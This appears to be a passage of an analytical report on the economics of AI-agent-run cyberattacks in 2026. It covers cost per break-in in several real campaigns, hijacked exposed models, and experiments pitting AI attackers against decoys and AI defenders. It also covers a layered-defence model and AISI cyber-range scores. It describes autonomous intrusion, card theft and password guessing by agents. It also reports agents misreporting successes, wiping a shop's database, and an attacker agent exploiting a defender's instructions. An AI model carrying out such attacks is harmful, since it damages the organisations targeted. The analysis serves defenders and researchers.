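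Spies probably often fall in between, because the same secret can be in several places. A government's negotiating position might be in the files of its foreign ministry, its president's office, an embassy, an adviser's think tank or an allied government. A spy who tries five such places, each with a 4.5% chance of success, has a 21% chance of getting into at least one. That is much higher than the chance from a single try, but far below the near certainty of trying the full list. The advantage also shrinks if the five organisations warn one another.

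Meyers told Kapko that the group's targets reflected a diverse mission, focused on sectors and regions that matter to Beijing economically or politically. That suggests the group values many organisations and depends on few of them. Still, some targets may be worth far more than others, as in Herley's account of targeted attackers, and nine think tanks may not make up for one defence ministry.

A state that wants to spy on one especially valuable target has a reason to leave it out of a mass campaign. Suppose access to a ministry is worth $10 million to the state. A patient team has a 30% chance of getting in, while a noisy AI agent has a 4.5% chance and alerts the ministry if it fails, which ruins the team's chance. Sending the agent first would cost the state about $2.5 million in expected value, however little it paid for tokens. The targets in large AI-run campaigns may therefore be mostly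 ones that the attackers were willing to lose.

Vapor Panda's target list doesn't fit that explanation well, since it included foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and a European prime minister's office. The group may have had other ways into the most important targets, or may have judged that a failed attempt would not put them on guard. Bot Mutiny reports CrowdStrike's finding that the group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. If ministries like these rarely react to a failed attempt, a spy can try again later, much as Mirai could with cameras.

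## What failed attempts cost in AI-run campaigns of 2026

Some of the best evidence about what failures cost in AI-run campaigns comes from control panels that hackers left open to the internet. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched for unprotected copies of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. He found about two dozen that hackers were using, and could watch the attacks in progress. The $5 cost per attempt for the invented mass attacker comes from the campaign run by the busiest of these hackers, who wrote in Chinese.

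Cairn's author says the tool wasn't designed for hacking. An operator gives it a target and a goal. Clubic's *Pour 5000 dollars, un hacker s'introduit dans plus de 100 sites d'entreprises* explains that the agents then post what they find to a shared board and change course when an approach fails. The instructions from the hacker in the article were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. From September 25, the agents worked through online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

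### Fifty dollars per break-in

Reuters reported that by mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into the sites of more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per success.

Each attempt on a site cost about $4.17, and one attempt in twelve succeeded. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) gives NorForge's own average as about $5 per task, including tasks that failed or that the operator stopped early. If a failed attempt destroys nothing, the attacker breaks even when the average successful break-in brings in the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Here that is $4.17 divided by one twelfth, or about $50, which is also the cost per success.

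If every attempt cost the same, the hacker spent about $4,580 on sites the agents never got into and about $420 on the ones they did. At a success rate of 1%, each break-in would have had to bring in $417 for the hacker to break even.

The 23 hours probably mattered less than the money, because the agents could attack many sites at once. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, 1,200 attempts would take 27,600 hours in total. To fit those hours into three weeks, the agents would have to attack about 55 sites at a time, or about four for each of the 14 control panels that NorForge linked to this hacker. One project NorForge tracked ran for more than five days, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*.

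The $5,000 is an estimate. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* notes that NorForge had no usage data. Fagerland inferred from the name of a software component that the agents ran on Claude Code with a cheap DeepSeek model. If the agents used a model that cost five times as much, each success cost $250.

### What the agents reached

Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's own records and asked them what had happened. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, described a separate site that contained only product support. The engine maker Cummins said it was investigating a possible attack on a site run by an outside supplier. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any,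 the hacker had taken from the victims.

NorForge itself confirmed one break-in, at an equipment seller's site, where the address the agent had recorded led to a hidden page for uploading files. For many of the others, the main evidence is what the agents wrote on the board. Agents can mistakenly report success, as those in the ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign did. If a fifth of the reported successes were false, the cost of each real success would rise from $50 to $62.50.

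According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to steal money later. Before an attack, an automated browser checked that the shop was taking orders. This check weeds out, with little effort, some of the victims that Herley would call not viable, but it doesn't help much if the agents then get into a server that holds only product manuals.

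### What the $50 leaves out

The estimate covers only tokens. The hacker also had to rent servers, spend time on the campaign, keep the access long enough to use it, and find a way to make money from it. The table below adds these one at a time. Only the first row comes from the campaign, and each later row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Total cost | Break-ins that pay | Value needed from each |
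|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | $5,000 | 100 | $50 |
| $1,000 for servers and 100 hours of labour at $20 | $8,000 | 100 | $80 |
| A fifth of the reported break-ins are false | $8,000 | 80 | $100 |
| Defenders close half of the rest before the hacker uses them | $8,000 | 40 | $200 |
| Only a quarter of what remains can earn anything | $8,000 | 10 | $800 |

The required value rises sixteenfold, mostly because fewer break-ins pay. Labour and servers add much less. An online shop that takes card payments could easily be worth $800 to a thief, but a support site probably isn't.

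Some of these missing numbers are available for a second campaign. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026), of the Israeli company Gambit Security, reconstructs the campaign from a server where the operator stored tools and stolen data. The operator ran Cairn together with two other free agent programs, Strix and Hermes. Between September 10 and 15, 2026, they launched 105 attack projects and gained some degree of access to at least 27 companies.

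@IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* (2026) explains that the $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of one scan for weaknesses, across 101 scans, not the full cost of breaking into a company. The scans cost about $2,570 in total, whereas Gambit estimates that the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI in all. If the 27 companies had been the only victims, that would have been $444 to $667 per company. The true figure is lower, because Sela counts at least tens of other victims since July, but it could still be several times $25.

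The operator also typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions, according to TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* (2026). If each prompt took five minutes, including reading the agent's answer, the work took about 163 hours. At $20 an hour, that labour would be worth about $3,250, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the AI bill. Both the five minutes and the wage are guesses, but the campaign would still be cheap if the labour cost several times as much.

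The agents in this campaign took at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records, which would cover an $18,000 AI bill if sold at three cents each. All of those records came from two companies. Most of the other break-ins may have earned very little, so an operator who had missed those two victims could have earned far less with nearly the same success rate.

@IT describes how this operator used website rankings to find busy shops, removed those on the big standard e-commerce platforms and looked for ones with custom code. Custom code is more likely to contain mistakes that nobody has found. It also makes attacks on different shops less likely to fail together, because a patch for one shop's private code wouldn't protect the next shop.

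An agent can ruin a successful intrusion through carelessness. At a bicycle retailer, an agent deleted its working files with a rule so broad that it wiped 180 database tables, including backups made by the site's administrators. Thieves who put card-stealing code on a shop's website need the shop to stay open and its owner to suspect nothing, and wiping its database tables threatens both.

### A few dollars per failure

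Nothing in the accounts of either campaign suggests that a failed attempt cost the attacker much beyond the AI bill. But even a small extra loss per failure would have mattered in the NorForge campaign, which had eleven failures for each success. If a break-in was worth $100 on average, twice its break-even value, a loss of $4.55 per failed site would have wiped out the profit. At $1,000 per break-in, it would have taken a loss of about $86.

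The most obvious small loss from a failed attempt is a blocked internet address. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), which covers Google's threat report for the third quarter of 2026, describes how one attacker limited this loss. The attacker's agents changed addresses automatically and worked from inside another victim's cloud account, so their traffic came from addresses that looked legitimate. They collected thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours.

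The open panels were a bigger danger to the hacker than any single failure. They listed the targets and the weaknesses that the agents had found, so a rival could have taken the results. They also showed buttons for stopping projects and sending agents to other targets, although NorForge did not test whether a stranger could use them. The panels contained passwords and keys too, and a scanning tool confirmed that 11% of these still worked.

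NorForge began warning victims and trying to get the panels taken down. If this had an even chance of closing every break-in before the hacker earned anything, the break-even value would double from $50 to $100. But the hacker could repeat the campaign for another $5,000 unless somebody identified them.

### When to give up on a target

In the FortiGate campaign of January and February, which AWS calls an assembly line for cybercrime, the operator followed attack plans written by AI services, complete with expected success rates and time estimates. When a plan didn't work, the operator could not fix it, which helps explain why the operator moved on to easier targets. The notes on one company that the operator had already broken into described its most important systems as "well-protected".

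AWS does not say how many firewalls the operator tried to get into more than 600, or what the AI services cost, so nobody can calculate the success rate or the cost per attempt. The campaign is more useful as evidence of how an attacker behaves when there are plenty of other targets. The operator lost so little by giving up on a target that they normally did so at any difficulty.

In several networks the operator also went beyond the firewalls. It took the complete password database and then targeted the backups, which AWS regards as likely preparation for ransomware. An operator at that stage has more to lose at each company, as the invented ransomware gang did, but this one evidently still preferred to leave.

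The Cairn agents mostly stayed on their targets. An attacker should give up on a target when another hour there costs more than it is likely to bring in. If a 23-hour attempt costs $5, each hour costs about 22 cents. For a break-in worth $500, another hour is worth paying for if its chance of success is above 0.04%. A person whose time is worth $20 an hour would need a 4% chance. Agents may therefore spend days attacking a target that a human would abandon after an afternoon.

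Amazon found AI agents attacking universities in East Asia. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes the campaign, which began on September 8, 2026. The operator, probably linked to China, gave Cairn a list of internet addresses and told it to get control of a machine. At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours trying to take control of a database server that required no password, and failed. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, none of which worked.

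Then the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program on the network. About 11 minutes after they started mapping how the program worked, they could write files to its server. By then they had made tens of thousands of mistakes on a live network without being shut out. They had averaged about 375 guesses per username. Even if some of those accounts had locked, the imaging program would still have been open to attack.

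The operator later connected the agents to a second university that ran the same program, and Amazon believes the operator had broken in through the same flaw. Each use of a secret flaw risks exposing it, but these agents found theirs in about a day. If their time cost about as much as in the NorForge campaign, a replacement would cost a few dollars, provided another flaw is as easy to find. One lucky discovery doesn't show how often that is true, but if agents can find such flaws regularly, losing one would no longer be a large part of the failure loss.

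Being able to keep trying with little effort also helps attackers who want to get into particular organisations. In August and September 2026, a small team or a single person used Cairn against at least 19 organisations, including semiconductor companies, defence bodies and human rights groups. Unit 42 thinks the purpose was probably to gather intelligence for China. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers gained access to or took data from 10 of them.

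The attackers ran 25 operations, lasting from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. When a target resisted a cheap DeepSeek model, they appear to have switched to a stronger one. So at least some of these organisations did not become harder to attack after a failed attempt, or not by enough to deter the attackers. This is evidence against the view that one mistake ends a targeted intrusion.

The spies' success rate of 10 in 19 is far higher than the NorForge hacker's one in twelve, but the two are hard to compare. The spies counted as successful if they reached data in any way, whereas the NorForge hacker wanted to run commands on the server. The spies also had help, since one task came with a company's remote-access addresses and shared passwords, which somebody must have collected beforehand. Those passwords would have been useless anywhere else, so if a failed attempt had led the company to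 change them, the attackers would have lost the use of them as well as the tokens they had spent.

### Making somebody else pay

Some attackers avoid even the $5 by hijacking other people's AI models. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an AI model left unprotected on the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that a hacking tool found the decoy and sent it a full set of instructions. The model was supposed to plan and run attacks for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Its tasks included looking for new targets, stealing databases and passwords, and installing programs that use a victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency.

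The owner of a hijacked model pays for its computing, much as the owners of infected cameras paid for Mirai's probes. If hijacking cut the cost of an attempt to one cent, an attacker who succeeded one time in twelve would break even at 12 cents per victim. A hijacked computer sells for about that much in Herley's figures, so an agent running on stolen computing could perhaps make money even from victims worth so little.

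Hijacking also protects the attacker from account bans. A provider that notices the abuse will trace it to the owner of the model or of the stolen key, so the attacker stays anonymous and can move to another model.

Symantec's decoy received the instructions but did not carry them out, so the case shows what the operators intended but not what they achieved or how often this method works. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people or programs checking for models, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed settings, which suggests plenty of demand for free models. The supply is less certain because owners can shut out attackers once they notice an unusual bill. Operators whose tool sends instructions to any model it finds will also sometimes reveal those instructions to researchers.

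In September 2026 Google described the cost of access to premium models and powerful computers as "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. This can be consistent with Symantec's finding, because the cost gives attackers a reason to steal access. Google's researchers also found a server that organised more than 23,800 stolen keys and passwords, including keys for AI services.

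The barrier also depends on how much an attacker must spend before earning anything. Five dollars per site is very little, but the NorForge hacker had used about $5,000 worth of tokens without any known income, and Gambit's operator spent $7,005.71 in four weeks. Herley's warning about small budgets applies here, because an attacker with $50 could try only about 12 sites at $4.17 each. With a one in twelve chance at each site, all 12 would fail 35% of the time.

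However, Google's finding is about premium models, which many attackers seem to manage without. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued a notice about a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. O Liberal (2026) reports that the centre attributes the rise to attackers combining agent programs made for security testing with cheap, capable open models. Others buy access to models from illegal resellers. Cost may therefore keep attackers from using the best models, but not from running a campaign.

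The British agency judged that the flaws in these attacks were not new and the tools were ordinary, but that attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost. An attacker who uses only known flaws has no secret to lose, so this judgement fits the view that mass attackers lose only what they spend on each attempt. The flaw in the medical imaging program is an exception, although the agents came to it only after a day of more ordinary methods.

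The notice adds that some of the attacks made services unavailable. Automated probing can do this without breaching the system, so a victim may still lose a day's business to a failed attempt that cost the attacker $5.

### Only the careless ones

Researchers learned about most of these campaigns because the attackers or their AI agents made mistakes. NorForge found open panels, and so did Amazon in the university case. The FortiGate operator kept plans and victims' data unencrypted on a public server. Unit 42 could read the DeepSeek agent's logs only because the agent had put them online. This evidence therefore includes few attackers who lock their panels and encrypt their files.

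A small group of careless attackers can account for most of the campaigns that researchers discover. For example, if 20% of attackers were careless and researchers discovered half of their campaigns, but only 2% of the campaigns run by the careful 80%, careless attackers would account for 86% of discovered campaigns.

This matters most for the failure loss. Attackers with a lot to lose have the most reason to hide, so the campaigns that come to light are probably disproportionately run by people who lose little when an attempt fails. A spy with a valuable position inside a ministry, for example, would be foolish to leave a control panel open. The low losses in these cases are therefore good evidence about attackers like the NorForge hacker, but much weaker evidence about other attackers.

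The risk of exposure can't be estimated from these cases, because every campaign in the sample was exposed. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many campaigns stayed hidden.

Estimates of success rates could be too high or too low. Careful operators may be more skilled and succeed more often, or they may be so cautious that they attempt much less. In the summer of 2026, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that most of the AI attacks his company saw were "not very successful". The campaigns of that autumn did considerably better, but campaigns with many victims are also more likely to make the news.

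NorForge's evidence avoids part of this problem because the Cairn panels listed failures too, while a researcher who starts with victims sees only the attacks that worked. About one in ten of the 1,269 projects that NorForge tracked succeeded. The Chinese-speaking hacker ran 1,139 of those projects, so the success rate mostly reflects one person's methods and choice of targets.

AI companies can see how customers use their models, so Anthropic didn't need an unlocked server to discover the espionage campaign that ran on Claude Code. But a provider can't see what someone does with a downloaded model on a private machine, which gives careful attackers good reason to use one.

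Even a complete set of the attackers' records wouldn't show what the defenders did. An agent's log shows that a password was wrong, but not whether an alarm went off, whether anybody looked at it, or what would have happened if they had. The university agents may have been able to keep going through 30,000 wrong guesses because nobody was watching, or because the people watching did nothing that could stop them.

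## Whether defenders who respond stop AI agents

The best evidence about defenders comes from experiments that record both attackers and defenders. How much an operator loses when defenders stop its AI agent depends on how they stop it. Hardening means closing weaknesses in advance, for example by changing a factory password. If hardening makes an agent fail, its operator loses only what it spent on the attempt. An alert notifies defenders of an attack, but the attacker loses nothing from the alert itself. A response removes the attacker, for example by blocking an address or changing a stolen password. Only a response causes the failure loss that a sandbox leaves out.

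### Sixty attempts to steal some records

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which a small language model tried to steal invented records from a small web service built for the test. The model made 20 attempts under each of three conditions. It succeeded every time when a debugging page leaked the real key to the records, and never when the page was removed. In the third condition, the page gave out a fake key, and using it got the client banned for 15 minutes. The model again stole nothing, and it was caught using the fake key in 19 of the 20 sessions.

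Hardening alone therefore prevented the thefts, while the decoy added detection and a ban. But the service had only one known weakness, so once Ghifiardi had closed it, there were no thefts left for a ban to prevent. In a network with a second way in, a ban might have stopped the agent before it reached that one. Even with no successes in 20 sessions, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as 16%.

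The decoy worked partly because it replaced the real leak. An agent that has already found a way in has little reason to keep looking. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put decoys beside the leaking page and used a somewhat larger model. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them, read the real key and took the records within six requests.

Bans can be very fast. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacking program logged in to a decoy server and lost access to the real service about 0.3 seconds later, even though it held a valid key. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. Still, a 15-minute ban is a minor setback for an attacker who can wait or return from a different address. When Ghifiardi sent several agents at once, the service banned only those that used the fake key.

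In one of those trials, a legitimate agent also used the fake key from the debugging page, even though it already had the correct one, and the service banned it. Mistakes like this make harsh automatic responses risky. If one client in 1,000 were an attacker, and 95% of attackers and 1% of legitimate agents used the fake key, only about 9% of the clients the service banned would be attackers.

### Defenders with a head start

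In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested AI defenders on whole networks by setting one AI agent to attack while others defended (*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*). The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken. The defenders ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. The paper reports a single result for each combination of network and defence, so small differences may be due to chance.

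The first tests used simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines, and the attacker had an hour. Each machine held a flag, a planted file that proves an attacker got in. Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 flags in the small network and 20 of 30 in the large one. When defenders controlled every machine, the attacker captured none in either network, whichever model was defending. A single Opus defender with access to all 30 machines cost $1.31.

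These defenders succeeded mainly by hardening. In the small network, a single defender secured all six machines within three minutes, while the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag even with no defender. In the large network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company could not do this, because its customers and staff need the servers. The experiment scored only the flags, so the defenders were not penalized for making the servers unreachable.

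Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two more realistic networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments and employs some of the researchers. One network imitated a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network and administrator passwords for its machines, all of which the attacker had to discover for itself.

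| Network | Defender | Length of attack | First detection | Attacker contained | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | – | – | 11 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | About 2 h | No | 6 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | About 20 min | No | 11 |
| Healthcare and government | None | About 48 h in total | – | – | 16 |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 32 min | After 48 min | 0 |
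| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | Never | No | 0 |

The Opus defender on the healthcare and government network gave the best example of a response that worked. It noticed the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get around the block and failed.

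But alias2-mini did equally well on that network without noticing the attack. It put firewall rules on its own machine by mistake and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. The attacker had taken over the undefended network despite those same protections, but it had needed several sessions and had taken only three machines in the first, which lasted about four hours. The researchers ended both defended runs because the attacker had stopped making progress. With another 40 hours it might have found a way in, at least against alias2-mini.

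On the technology company's network, neither defender managed to remove the attacker. The Opus defender detected thousands of password guesses, blocked the attacker's address and changed the passwords of every account in the company's central directory. This roughly tripled the time the attacker needed. But the defender left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, where the attacker logged in and read the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands. The attacker took over six machines instead of 11. One undefended run had also ended at six because some workstations crashed, so the delay is better evidence of the defender's effect than the number of machines.

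The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker much sooner but changed no passwords. Four hours in, it locked itself out of its own machine. Across the four defended runs, the defender that noticed the attack fastest lost the most machines, and one that never noticed lost none. The results depended more on what the defenders had secured and what they did after an alert than on how soon the alert came.

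A defender can also give an attacker something new to steal. In another run, the two agents shared a machine, and the attacker found the defender's instructions there and used the administrator passwords in them to get around all the hardening. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

### Noisy agents

These defenders might have done worse against a more careful attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the attacker to be stealthy, but it still scanned widely and tried thousands of passwords. On the healthcare and government network, it set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. The researchers say their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks.

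Agents were also noisy in a larger experiment, published in June 2026. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran six AI systems three times each on eight simulated corporate networks with 156 machines in total. Some networks had decoy servers or antivirus software, and some had a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its Codex programming agent, completed about 32% of the tasks in an average run and 44% of them at least once across its three runs.

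The agents could recover from some defences. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file that an agent had used to control a server, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain control. The software had left the agent's way in open, so the agent lost little from the failure.

The agents also repeatedly set off decoys and triggered warnings in the logs, partly because the experimenters had told them to "Iterate aggressively" and to favour reaching many machines. Liu and colleagues did not run the same networks with and without defenders, so they can't tell how many successes the defences prevented.

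An agent that makes less noise is more likely to succeed before a defender removes it. If each try has a 5% chance of success, cutting the chance of removal per try from 10% to 1% raises the agent's chance of succeeding first from 33% to 83%. A quieter agent will probably work more slowly, but that matters less if it costs little to run.

How easily defenders detect an agent also depends on their alerting system. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI sent agents into a test copy of its own research platform, with the same monitoring as the real one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts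 to use credentials. AISI doesn't describe anyone trying to stop the agents, so the exercise tested alerts but not responses.

### A hardened network with nobody responding

AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, has some defensive tools, unlike earlier ranges such as The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that automatically protects individual computers. AISI did not plant a way in, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions.

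The results, published on December 1, 2026, show how quickly hardening can stop being enough. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than 15.4 hours, and a typical run cost $168.

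The hardening that stopped Ghifiardi's small model or Opus 4.6 might not stop a newer model. GPT-6.2 Astra can study an unfamiliar system and build its own tools to attack it, so closing the obvious weaknesses may only delay it. Newer models might also make better defenders, but Zero Energy had no defending agent, so it could not test that.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's design, warned against overinterpreting the result. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also said that defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del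 Reino Unido*.

Lohn's 2026 paper on large-scale attacks includes a simple model of this race. If defenders find and remove intruders at a constant rate, taking *M* hours on average, an attack that needs *T* hours finishes first with probability

e^(−*T*/*M*).

A 15.4-hour attack would finish before defenders respond 81% of the time if they take three days on average, 21% of the time if they average ten hours, and about one time in five million if they average one hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would finish first 59% of the time against defenders who average ten hours. These figures assume that the agent would work at the same speed if it had to hide, and that defenders never overlook an intruder. A company that checks its alerts only on weekdays would do much worse against an attack over a weekend.

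### How layers of defence add up

Defenders can also make an attacker get past several defences, such as a firewall, a login code and limits on what each account may do. Suppose an organisation has *n* defences, each of which fails against a given attack with probability *p*. If the defences fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability *p*^*n*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks succeeds is then

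1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

For example, if each defence fails 10% of the time, 1,000 attacks have a 63% chance of breaching an organisation with three defences. With four defences the chance is about 10%, and with five it is 1%. Each extra defence roughly offsets a tenfold increase in the number of attacks. Lohn therefore thinks defenders may be able to withstand enormous numbers of AI-run attacks by adding a few good defences.

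That formula assumes each attack starts from scratch, but an intelligent attacker can learn. In Lohn's other version, an attacker who gets past a defence can do so again at will and moves on to the next one. The attacker continues until every defence is beaten or the defenders notice. If they notice, they repair everything the attacker has broken, and the attacker has to begin again.

Each defence takes an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* failed tries to beat. If each of those tries goes unnoticed with probability *u*, Lohn estimates a campaign's chance of success as

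*u*^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*).

In Lohn's example, an attacker faces 15 defences, and each try has a 5% chance of beating a defence and a 5% chance of being detected. The attacker fails 19 times on average before beating each defence, so a campaign has to go undetected through 285 failed tries. The chance of doing so is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. Over 100,000 campaigns, the chance of at least one breach is 4.4%, in line with Lohn's figure of less than 5%.

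However, this calculation assumes every attacker has average luck, and with 100,000 campaigns the defender has to worry about the luckiest. Some attackers will get past a defence on the first or second try, leaving defenders very little to notice. On each try, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past the defence and a 4.75% chance of failing and being noticed. The chance of getting past each defence before being noticed is therefore 5/9.75, or 51%.

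The chance of doing that 15 times in a row is about one in 22,000. Out of 100,000 campaigns, four or five would succeed on average. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 99%, not 4.4%, and the organisation would need 22 defences, not 15, to bring that chance below 5%.

Lohn's broader point still holds after this correction, because each extra defence roughly halves a campaign's chance of success. Better detection also helps. With 15 defences, raising the chance of detection from 5% to 10% per try lowers the chance of a breach from 99% to about 1%.

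But in the model, every detection leads to a complete repair. If defenders acted on only half of what they noticed, nearly 300 of the 100,000 campaigns would succeed. The Opus defender on the technology company's network made only a partial repair.

When defenders change a password or repair a flaw because of one attacker, they also shut out any others who were relying on it. Lohn mentions this benefit to defenders but leaves it out of the model. It would matter most if many attackers used the same few methods, as operators who download the same free agent program might.

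### One mistake behind several defences

Multiplying the failure rates of defences makes sense only if the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. In two of the experiments, a single mistake undermined several defences at once. On the technology company's network, the easiest way around the other defences was the monitoring system, which was meant to be an additional defence. It still had its factory passwords, and the attacker used them to get the defender's new passwords and run commands on other machines.

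In Zero Energy, a badly configured router let the models skip the outer machines that AISI had meant them to break into first and reach internal servers directly. The models still had no passwords and a lot of work left to do. If specialists can miss such a mistake in a small network they built for a test, many real companies probably have similar ones.

Five defences that each fail 10% of the time give 1,000 independent attacks only a 1% chance of causing a breach. If a stolen administrator password lets an attacker switch off three of those defences, the attacker has only two left to beat and gets through 1% of the time. At least one of 1,000 attempts would then almost certainly succeed.

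Adding more defences doesn't help much if the same password controls them all. If 2% of organisations have a mistake that lets an attacker get around every defence, and attackers can reliably find it, the average chance of a breach can't fall below 2% however many defences each organisation adds. An organisation with such a mistake would do better to find it, or to put one defence under somebody else's control, than to add more defences.

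The attacks may not be independent either. In Zero Energy, the two newer models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, while the older one failed every time. Extra attempts would have made little difference in either case, because success depended much more on the model's ability than on luck. Lohn's formula for independent attacks is most useful when a model succeeds only some of the time. An organisation that has withstood a thousand attempts by one model shouldn't assume it can withstand the next model.

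### Easier victims elsewhere

All of these calculations concern one organisation that the attacker has to get into. A mass attacker can go somewhere else.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they defended only one machine. In their 30-machine network, ten web servers had the same weakness. A defender on one of them made that server unreachable, so the attacker broke into the other nine and ended with 18 flags instead of 20. When the defender protected one of ten similar employee computers instead, the attacker captured 20 or 21. In the six-machine network, which had two web servers, the attacker used the undefended one and still captured four flags.

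The same thing can happen between organisations. Suppose an attacker spends $5 on each of 10,000 organisations. Nine thousand have six independent defences that each fail 10% of the time, and the other thousand have only one such defence. The attacker can expect about 100 breaches, almost all among the weakly defended thousand, at a cost of $500 each. If the 9,000 doubled their defences, the attacker would still get about 100 breaches, but if the weak thousand each added a second independent defence, the attacker would get only about ten, at $5,000 each.

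Defenders who respond well face a similar limit. If a strong organisation removes the agent within an hour, its operator loses one victim and a few dollars. A mass attacker loses much more if the response also protects other organisations, for example because the defenders share the address of the attacker's server. If that warning reached the thousand weak organisations early enough for half of them to block the attacker, the expected number of breaches would drop from 100 to 50, and each would cost the attacker $1,000.

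## What a sandbox score says about each kind of attacker

An attacker who can choose among 10,000 organisations will mostly break into the weakly defended ones, and AISI's first two cyber ranges simulate roughly that kind of network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes both as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has a foothold. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the other, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. An agent can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

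In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. By May a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI had meanwhile started on harder ranges. One of them, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine and requires network traffic to carry a signature that reveals tampering. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, no model had finished Doing Life by July, though Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23.

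In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can now download. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts (CAISI, 2026), and its safeguards did not block the attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the newest results, from December.

| Model | Date | Range | Completed attempts |
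|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | The Last Ones | 8 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
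| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |
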